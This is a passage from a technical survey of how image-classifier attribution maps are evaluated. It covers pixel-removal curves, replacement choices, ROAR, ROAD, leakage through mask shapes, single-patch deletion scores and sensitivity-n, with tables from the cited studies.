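The artefacts that worried Srinivas and Fleuret are part of a wider problem called distribution shift, which is a difference between the test images and the training images. Image classifiers are trained on photographs, and a photograph with thousands of black dots on it resembles nothing in ImageNet. The output can fall because of this difference as well as because of lost evidence, and the curve shows only the total fall.

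Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, tried to separate the two causes. They removed pixels from ImageNet photographs in the orders given by six attribution methods and in random order, then ran VGG-16 on the results. At first, random removal lowered the output faster than Grad-CAM's order did, but its advantage shrank as they removed more pixels. The gradient, Guided Backprop and deconvolution did better than the other three methods, whether zeros or noise replaced the removed pixels. The top-ranked pixels of these three maps are scattered across the image, much like randomly chosen ones, whereas Grad-CAM's form solid patches.

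To check whether the scattering itself mattered, they selected the top $N$ pixels of the Grad-CAM map, with $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000 out of about 50,000, and removed them in random order. This lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's order or random removal across the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was largest about halfway through the $N$ pixels. It had to disappear by the end, because both procedures had removed the same pixels.

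Both the location of the pixels and their isolation from one another mattered. Distribution shift may not explain the whole effect of isolation, because scattered removal could also destroy more evidence. Black dots all over a dog damage every part of it, while a solid patch over its head leaves the legs intact. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change how isolated the pixels were without also changing the area the pixels covered.

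How strange an altered image is also depends on the network. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, removed regions in random order and averaged the probability of the original class over the whole test. They take a high average as a sign that the network copes well with the replacement. When the replacement was the mean colour, two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture but different training gave very different averages on the same altered images. The standard version lost confidence quickly. The other, which had been trained on heavily altered images, still gave the correct class with confidence when flat patches covered much of the photograph.

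Natural-looking replacements can also cause problems. When Blücher and colleagues filled the gaps with pieces of random training photographs, the output fell steeply because the network now had evidence for two classes. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, kept the output highest. Simple replacements such as the mean colour lowered the output less with a few large regions than with many small ones, while inpainting worked better with small regions, which are easier to fill convincingly. Across their experiments, changing the replacement typically moved the average by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

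An unusual enough replacement can hide the differences between maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a breast MRI classifier, a vision transformer that also let them leave patches out completely. When they replaced patches with "black", a value far below anything in the scans, removing patches in a random order gave a deletion score of 0.355, and the six class-specific maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they left patches out, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best maps, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. These two methods swapped places from one replacement to another, but the differences between them were well within the margin of error, so their ranking is a less reliable finding than the loss of contrast with the random order.

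### Eleven replacements on ResNet-50

Picard and colleagues tested how far the choice of replacement changes rankings on a convolutional network. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they computed the deletion scores of over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 validation images and repeated the calculation with different replacements. For insertion, they evaluated 14,000 maps with 11 replacements:

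- five constant colours: zero, a random colour, the mean and median colours of the whole dataset, and the mean colour of the image itself;
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- two replacements that treat the image as a sum of waves and scramble either the strengths of the waves or their phases, which determine where the peaks fall.

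The deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it. The insertion ranking changed much less, but Picard and colleagues argue against preferring insertion for that reason. At every step they measured the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image, using the network's activations instead of the raw pixels. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly close to it.

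According to Picard and colleagues, the insertion rankings agree because a map does well on insertion if it gets the network away from the strange starting image in few steps, whatever the replacement was. If they are right, steady insertion rankings are little evidence of faithfulness. However, they did not test this explanation separately, and the rankings may not be as steady on other networks. When they repeated the study on a vision transformer with 9 replacements and 6,000 maps, the deletion ranking was as unstable as before and the insertion ranking was less steady than on ResNet-50.

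### Removing information without making the image strange

A network should not favour any class when given an image that contains only the replacement. Picard and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on eight such images, and it classified several of them with high confidence. Replacements like these add evidence for a class while removing evidence from the photograph. The probability of the tested class may therefore stay high after the original evidence is gone if the replacement favours that class, or fall too far if it favours another.

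They concluded that a good replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. They measured how much information was removed by how far the logits fell as more of the image was replaced, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

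This trade-off is plausible, but the two measurements overlap. Logits can fall because an image has become strange, and the experimenters need to distinguish that effect from the loss of relevant pixels. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from how they measured it.

Inpainting produces realistic images, but a few well-placed pixels can still disrupt the classifier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, used a simple form of inpainting to avoid visible artefacts in tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the output fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review describes this as running into adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not have this problem.

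Inpainting can also restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the experimenter removes it, but the inpainting program uses the surrounding snow to fill the gap with more snow. The network's output stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor score. In another of their examples, one map selected random pixels and another selected a structured region, but inpainting restored much the same picture in both cases, so the deletion score did not distinguish the maps.

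Blücher and colleagues found some support for inpainting. When they removed random regions from a vision transformer's input, diffusion inpainting and leaving the patches out completely gave similar average outputs. This suggests that inpainting doesn't usually restore much evidence. But a removal test concentrates on the regions a map ranks highly, so an average over random regions can't rule out failures like the one with the snow.

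Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement for each network. They search for an image that produces zero activations in the last layer before the logits, so that only that layer's biases contribute to the output. To keep the image somewhat natural, they describe it as a sum of waves, fix the strengths $r$ at their average over the dataset and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\ \Big\|h\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\Big\|^2.$$

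Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $h$ gives the activations before the final layer. The resulting pattern looks different for each network, which supports their view that no single colour or texture is neutral for every network. The pattern does not depend on the photograph under test, so it can't contain snow copied from the background.

In Picard and colleagues' comparison, the generated replacement removed information more efficiently than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. This was partly expected, because zero activations reduce the logits to the biases and limit the distance to the nearest training image, so the search directly improves both quantities they used to judge the replacement. Both guarantees apply only to the complete generated image, whereas most steps of a removal test use a photograph with pieces of that image pasted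 into it. They did not test whether the new replacement makes the ranking of attribution methods steadier, which someone choosing between methods would most want to know.

### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher and colleagues try to make the choice of replacement matter less by combining MoRF and LeRF. Let $A$ be the average probability of the class over a complete removal test, with a subscript for the order of removal. Their Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves:

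$$\mathrm{SRG}=A_{\mathrm{LeRF}}-A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}=\big(A_{\mathrm{LeRF}}-A_{\mathrm{random}}\big)+\big(A_{\mathrm{random}}-A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big).$$

The expression on the right adds up how much a map improves on a random order at each end of its ranking. A random map has an SRG of about zero, and a higher SRG is better.

MoRF and LeRF are combined because the replacement limits how much a map can improve on a random order under each. Suppose a harsh replacement brings the random order's average down to 0.2. A MoRF curve can't go below zero, so even a perfect map can gain at most 0.2, and the methods' scores end up close together. Under LeRF, a map can gain up to 0.8. With a gentle replacement that leaves the random order at 0.7, the limits are 0.7 for MoRF and 0.3 for LeRF. The two limits always add up to 1. Consistent with this, the experiments found that as the random order's average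 rose, the methods spread further apart under MoRF (correlation 0.88) and moved closer together under LeRF (correlation −0.92).

Blücher and colleagues tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five replacements, four numbers of regions from 25 to 5,000, and the two versions of ResNet-50. MoRF produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods and LeRF produced 23. SRG produced 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods and low-ranked ones. SRG's scores also varied less across the set-ups. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 with MoRF and 0.0128 with LeRF.

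They also report the SRG of each method in one set-up, with 25 regions on the standard ResNet-50 and a replacement computed from the neighbouring pixels:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same replacement as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Gradient | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.05 |

A region's Shapley value is how much it raises the output when it becomes visible, averaged over many combinations of the other regions. Calculating it requires a replacement for the hidden regions. Using the same replacement as the test raised the Shapley values' test score by 0.07, but they scored higher than LRP even with a different replacement.

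SRG corrects for how far a random order lowers the output, but not for how the replacement value changes the effect of removing each pixel. In the two-pixel example, a map that ranks pixel 2 first has an SRG of 1/3 with a replacement of 0 and −1/3 with a replacement of 1. Combining MoRF and LeRF doesn't help here, because LeRF gives no information beyond MoRF when the score is linear.

In a broader test, Picard and colleagues found that SRG's ranking of attribution methods still changed with the replacement. They compared 12 methods on a ResNet-50, using 10 replacements. They calculated SRG as insertion minus deletion, because insertion passes through the same images as LeRF in reverse if it starts from an image filled with the replacement that deletion uses. They explained the difference from Blücher and colleagues' result by that study's choice of replacements, none of which removed a lot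 of information.

That may be the main reason, but the studies differ in other ways. Picard and colleagues compared about twice as many methods, which gives the ranking more opportunities to change. They also define their scores with logits, whereas Blücher and colleagues use probabilities. Logits have no fixed minimum or maximum, so the argument that the two limits add up to 1 no longer applies. SRG probably removes one source of disagreement, but a researcher who uses it with one arbitrary replacement can't assume that another would give the same ranking.

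*From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this freedom as a security problem. It shows that apparently innocent changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly alter the results for several explanation methods, and it proposes ranking the methods across many settings. This makes it harder to pick a favourable replacement, although someone still has to decide which replacements to include. Another approach keeps the replacement but retrains the network on images that contain it, so that the replacement is no longer unfamiliar.

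## Retraining the network on altered images

An ordinary removal test runs the original network on images unlike any it was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed training a new network on altered images, so that the training and test images match. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

### How ROAR works

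The experimenter uses a trained network to compute an attribution map for every training and test image, and ranks each image's pixels by attribution. They replace a fixed fraction of the pixels in each image, starting with the highest-ranked, with the mean colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If the highest-ranked pixels were informative, the new network has little left to learn from and its accuracy should be low. Each combination of attribution method and fraction needs its own altered dataset.

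Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101 after removing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image. Because training involves chance, they trained five networks on each altered dataset and averaged the accuracies. For comparison, they also removed pixels in random order and in the order given by a Sobel edge filter. Neither order depends on the network, so an attribution method ought to beat both.

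Retraining makes a large difference when pixels are removed in random order. With 90% of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information about the class, but the original network could not use it.

The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in percent, after removal of 90% of the pixels. Lower is better.

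| Order of removal | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

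The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop generally did worse here than random removal. But with only 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backprop lowered accuracy slightly more than the random order on all three datasets. This exception appears in Hooker and colleagues' own figures, although they write that all three methods did worse at every level.

SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, removing 90% of the pixels in its order left the accuracy at 65.02%, almost the same as with whole images. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. In the table, both start from the gradient. The two are closely related, because for any set of scores $g$

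$$\text{mean}(g^2)=\operatorname{Var}(g)+\big(\text{mean}(g)\big)^2,$$

and Hooker and colleagues found that the last term was small for many images.

Squaring the scores in a single map ranks pixels by absolute value, and this brought the three basic methods slightly ahead of random. So part of their poor result comes from ranking pixels by signed scores, which puts the strongest evidence against the class last. Hooker and colleagues left the much larger gain from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad unexplained, but they noticed that removing the pixels these two methods ranked highest seemed to remove whole objects, while the pixels removed with the other methods were scattered over the image.

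### A check on artificial data

To test ROAR where they knew which inputs were informative, Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 features:

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10}.$$

The class depends only on whether the random number $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of the vector $a$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$. A second random number, $\eta$, enters all 16 features with different weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a small amount of extra noise. The classifier was a linear model fitted by least squares.

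Hooker and colleagues then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, it did not fall until all twelve were gone. They conclude that the ordinary test made a completely wrong ranking look good and that ROAR showed it was wrong.

The ranking was less wrong than they suggest, because the linear model did use the uninformative features. In the informative ones, $\eta$ largely drowns out $z$, and a model can subtract $\eta$ with the help of features that contain little else. If $\varepsilon$ is independent in each feature, the least-squares weight on feature $i$ is proportional to

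$$a_i-d_i\,\frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2+0.01}.$$

For the twelve uninformative features, $a_i$ is zero, but the weight generally isn't. The original model fails when they are removed because it relied on them to subtract $\eta$. A retrained model can cancel $\eta$ with the remaining four features. The check therefore confirms that ROAR detects which features carry information about the class, but these can differ from the features the original model relied on.

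### A different network from the one explained

Hooker and colleagues raise the same objection in general terms, noting that the retrained network is a different network even though it has the original's architecture. They reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were uninformative or the image contains the same information elsewhere. They recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, because a sudden fall would show where the last copy of the information was removed.

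The reply does not cover faithful maps that score poorly. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, ROAR removes the snow from every photograph and the new network learns to recognise the dogs instead. Measuring at more levels would reveal this only if the map ranked the dogs next, which a faithful map need not do if the original network ignored them.

A drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence than the reply suggests, because it shows only that the removed pixels were informative about the class, not that the original network used them. Someone could cut the main object out of every photograph without using any network and might still get a good ROAR score. Hesse and colleagues add that ROAR compares attribution methods unfairly, because it scores each method with different retrained networks.

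Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets, including some for a reversed version of the test, and trained five networks on each.

### Information in the shape of the gaps

The reversed version keeps only the top-ranked pixels, which amounts to LeRF with retraining. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking reached 64.64% accuracy, those trained on only the bottom tenth reached 65.02%, and those trained on a random tenth reached about 38%. It would be odd if the top and bottom tenths each held nearly everything needed to tell bird species apart while a random tenth held so much less.

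The networks may have learned from the outline of the removed pixels, since a grey patch shaped like a bird still reveals that the image contained a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls this class information leakage. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the experimenter paints over it. The retrained network can still answer perfectly from the position of the paint, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

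Under LeRF, a map scores well if the retrained network's accuracy stays high, so leakage can give a useless map a good score. For example, if a map removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, the retrained network can tell the classes apart by the gaps alone.

Rong and colleagues make the argument precise with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels were removed, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

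$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the altered image. The first term on the right is what the image adds once the mask is known, which is the part the test is meant to measure. The second term is what the mask alone reveals. The third is what the mask still adds once the altered image is known. The equation holds because the image and mask together give the same total information about the class, whichever is seen first.

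In the left-or-right example, the mask carries one bit of information, which is enough to determine the class. Once the object is removed, the image adds nothing more. If the replacement pixels are easy to see, the mask can be recovered from the altered image, so the third term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If they hid the gap perfectly, the third term would be one bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as it should be with the object removed.

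The amount of information the altered images carry about their classes constrains the best possible accuracy but doesn't determine it exactly. With two equally common classes, zero bits allow no better than 50% accuracy and one bit allows 100%. With half a bit, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and about 89%.

Rong and colleagues measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 with eight methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same type as ResNet-50, on only the black-and-white masks. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to find the replaced pixels in altered images, and it made almost no mistakes when the replacement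 was the mean colour. The third term in the equation must then be close to zero, so nearly all the information in the mask counts towards the score.

### ROAD

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each gap from its surroundings. They set every removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

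If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation, so all the equations for an image are solved together. The procedure, called noisy linear imputation, then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.

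With this replacement, MoRF and LeRF ranked the eight methods on CIFAR-10 much more similarly. The table gives rank correlations between different versions of the test.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
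| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The last two rows suggested that retraining was no longer needed. Rong and colleagues named the version without retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and just over an hour with ROAR on the same machine.

The new replacement also changed how the methods ranked. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad ranked last under MoRF when pixels were replaced with the mean colour and the network was retrained. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first under both orders, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had performed best in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, ranked in the last two places.

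The results on Food 101 are less encouraging. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, with correlations of 0.81 for both orders of removal, so skipping retraining does seem to save time without changing the rankings much. But with retraining, the MoRF and LeRF rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, their correlation fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with noisy linear imputation. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often so close that small differences could change their order.

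Another experiment suggests that leakage does not explain all of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. Rong and colleagues filled the gaps in CIFAR-10 images with a generative adversarial network, an image generator that hid the mask better than linear imputation did. If leakage were the whole problem, agreement should have improved further, but the correlation between MoRF and LeRF was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generator may have caused other problems, since it sometimes added new patterns, such as markings on a dog's coat, and worked poorly when most of the image was missing. The two orders also measure partly different things, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

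### An advantage for blurry maps

Hiding the mask leaves another effect of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that use no information about the network or the image. One removed pixels at random, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained a ResNet-50 on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and obtained these accuracies:

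| Pixels removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The map that marks a solid rectangle would score far higher under ROAR than the one that marks scattered dots, although both are worthless as explanations. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a network can learn to fill in scattered missing pixels from those around them, but it cannot recover what was under a solid block.

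SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat a random order that removes isolated pixels, but these two methods remove solid regions. A fairer comparison would remove random regions of similar size, and Hooker and colleagues did not include one. This weakens the case for both methods.

Song and colleagues then tested whether blurring a map improves its score. They start from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If someone processes a map without access to the network, the result can't contain more information about the network than the map did. With $Z$ for the network and the attribution method, $A$ for the map and $\tilde A$ for the processed map,

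$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

where conditioning on $X$ means that the image stays fixed.

ROAR scores can improve even when the attribution maps stop depending on the network. Suppose each image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the class equals the first pixel. A map ranks the first or the second pixel higher, depending on the network. Removing the top-ranked pixel destroys the class information only when that pixel is the first. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the class information disappears every time and the ROAR score improves. Such an improvement is possible but not guaranteed, since a fixed map that always ranked the second pixel higher would make the score worse.

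Song and colleagues processed maps either with a light Gaussian blur or with a maximum filter, which replaced each score with the highest score in the three-by-three square around it. They used nine maps, three removal levels, and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The blur improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the maximum filter did so in 74. Under ROAD, the figures were 78 and 76. Only Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, gave no clear result.

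ROAD's replacement may add to the advantage of blurry maps. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels, so linear imputation can nearly restore a lone missing pixel. Removing the pixels selected by a map therefore loses very little of the image when those pixels are scattered. In the middle of a large gap, imputation must rely on distant pixels and produces a smooth smear.

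Song and colleagues also measured the roughness of each unprocessed map by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. A linear fit using total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy among maps, depending on the dataset and the removal level. They recommend reporting total variation beside any ROAR score.

However, neither this correlation nor the blurring experiment proves that the scores are wrong. Blurring a grainy map adds no information, but it could make the map's ranking more accurate, just as averaging several noisy thermometer readings usually gives a better estimate than any one reading. Song and colleagues claim only that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence of more information about the network, and the data support that. The random rectangles are clearer evidence of a bias, because they contained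 nothing to refine.

There were signs of the problem in a much earlier experiment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, introduced InputIBA, which adds noise to the image and gives high scores to the pixels it must leave clear to preserve the prediction. On CIFAR-10, its ROAR result was slightly worse than those of Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, a method that searches for a smooth mask. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness was responsible, and the difference disappeared when they smoothed InputIBA's maps. They still read the results as showing that all these methods identify important features. Smoothness may have had a larger effect on other methods in the same experiment. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which both produce grainy maps, did not reduce accuracy until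 70% of the pixels were gone.

### Deleting one patch at a time

The in-domain single-deletion score of Hesse and colleagues avoids both the leakage and the repeated retraining. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and fine-tune a trained network once, for 30 passes through ImageNet. Half of the training images stay intact, and each of the others has one randomly chosen patch replaced with the mean colour.

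The test uses exactly these two kinds of image. For each photograph, the experimenter deletes one patch, records how far the logit of the correct class falls, restores the patch and goes on to the next. They also add up the attribution scores inside each patch. The score for the photograph is the rank correlation $r$ between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and the final score is the average over $N$ photographs:

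$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\{A_{n,m}\big\}_{m=1}^{16},\ \big\{f(x_n)-f(x_n^{(m)})\big\}_{m=1}^{16}\Big).$$

Here $A_{n,m}$ is the sum for patch $m$ of photograph $n$, and $x_n^{(m)}$ is the photograph without that patch. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

The position of the deleted patch can't leak the class, because it is random during training and the test uses all 16 positions for every photograph. In the notation of Rong and colleagues, $I(C;M)=0$. The patches are squares on a fixed grid because regions that followed the outlines of objects would leak the class.

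Fine-tuning still changes the network, but much less than ROAR does. The ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images missing the patch whose removal does the most damage, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, so the network had become better at handling gaps. The probability of the correct class differed by an average of 0.049 between the original and fine-tuned networks, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Fine-tuning took about seven hours, and the same network was then used for every attribution method.

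These are some of the scores on ResNet-50, with the scores from the same test on the original network for comparison:

| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.168 | 0.075 |
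| Input times gradient | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 0.090 | 0.049 |

Fine-tuning moved Integrated Gradients with a random reference ahead of Grad-CAM. The random reference also beat a zero reference, which was surprising because the deleted patches were themselves set to zero. The scores are low throughout. One reason may be that rank correlation weights every position in the ranking equally. Many photographs have several patches of plain background whose removal hardly changes the logit, and misordering those lowers a map's score as much as misordering the patches that matter.

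The single-deletion result for SmoothGrad-Squared contradicts its ROAR result. Applied to Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, it reduced ROAR accuracy after 90% removal from 68.20% to 29.41%, a large improvement, but it also lowered the single-deletion score from 0.196 to 0.075. Some of this difference could come from an advantage for smooth maps in ROAR. Losing the sign of the attributions probably matters too, because taking absolute values alone lowered the single-deletion score of Integrated Gradients to 0.111.

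Hesse and colleagues studied signs further with an ordinary removal test. Absolute values did better when the researchers computed the map once, from the intact photograph, but the signed versions of input times gradient and Integrated Gradients did best when they recomputed the map after every deletion. They suggest that signs are informative about small changes to an image and that magnitudes matter more after large ones. If so, deleting a single patch and ROAR's 90% removal test different aspects of the same map.

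The ranking of methods depended little on the details of the test. Replacing the patches with random noise or blur, and fine-tuning the network to match, gave rankings that correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the original one. These rankings were far more consistent than the deletion rankings Picard and colleagues obtained, though Hesse and colleagues tried only three replacements. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so the test could hardly separate them and needs coarser patches to give a usable result.

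The score uses only the order of the drops, so it doesn't depend on a network's general confidence. This let Hesse and colleagues compare networks as well as methods. Most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on a vision transformer. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers. They were higher in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and usually higher still in those that also had no bias terms. Maps of the logit scored higher than maps of the probability. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores.

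BagNet-33 had by far the highest score, 0.797. The network evaluates small pieces of the image separately and averages the results, which makes its decisions easier to trace. A high score was to be expected because deleting one patch removes little more than that patch's own contribution, as the test assumes.

In most networks, patches interact, so deleting a single patch can miss evidence altogether. If either of a dog's ears is enough to produce the logit, deleting the patch with one ear doesn't change the logit, and a map that correctly highlights both ears scores no better for doing so. Redundant evidence is also a problem for ROAR, but there the retrained network can switch to it, while in single deletion it is still in the image when the experimenter measures the drop.

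## Scores that test the size of attributions

A removal curve depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. In the four-region example, where the regions contribute 4, 3, 1 and −2 to a linear score, a map with exactly those values has an AOPC of 5.0. A map with the values 10, 2, 1 and 0 has the same AOPC, although it gives the first region five times the importance of the second and does not show that the last one counts against the class. People who look at a heatmap usually assume that a bright region matters much more than a faint one, but removal curves do not test that assumption.

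Three scores test the size of attributions in much the same way. The experimenter alters a set of pixels, adds up their attribution scores and checks whether the total matches the drop in the network's output.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called sensitivity-n. A map has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ pixels,

$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i=f(x)-f(x_{S\to 0}),$$

where $x_{S\to 0}$ is the image with those pixels set to zero. If $n$ is the total number of pixels, this is completeness with a zero reference. If $n$ is 1, each score must equal the drop from removing that pixel alone, which is what single-pixel occlusion measures.

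The idea came from the handwritten zero on which Integrated Gradients overtook occlusion after about 20 pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspected that no single pixel in the middle of the digit mattered much, but that changing several together lowered the output. If so, Integrated Gradients would better capture the pixels' joint effect, while occlusion would describe each pixel in isolation.

If a map satisfies sensitivity-n for every $n$, the drop in output from removing a set of pixels must equal the sum of the drops from removing each pixel alone, because the case $n=1$ fixes every score. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied all satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only when the model behaves linearly.

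In practice they measure how close a map comes to meeting this condition. For each $n$, from 1 to about 80% of the inputs, they draw 100 random sets of $n$ inputs and compute the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the drops. A correlation of 1 means the drops rise linearly with the summed scores. They average the result over about 1,000 examples.

Occlusion did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in all their experiments. They recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for the joint effects of many pixels. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all methods had correlations near 1 for almost every $n$, because the network was nearly linear. On Inception V3, a large convolutional network for ImageNet, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of the effect wrong.

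The correlation is a weaker test than the property itself. Every set has the same number of pixels, so adding 2 to every score adds $2n$ to every total and leaves the correlation unchanged. In the four-region example, the map 6, 5, 3, 0 gets a perfect 1, even though it shows no evidence against the class. The map 10, 2, 1, 0 gets 0.76. Correlations near 1 can't establish that a method reports negative evidence correctly, though Ancona and colleagues take them as a sign that their methods do. Their removal curves are better evidence, because the output rose when they removed pixels with negative scores.

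### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness by almost the same calculation:

$$\mu_F=\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}R_i,\ f(x)-f(x_{S\to v})\Big).$$

The replacement $v$ no longer has to be zero, and the experimenter picks one set size instead of trying a range. Bhatt and colleagues also sample the sets at random, which they warn may make the estimate inaccurate.

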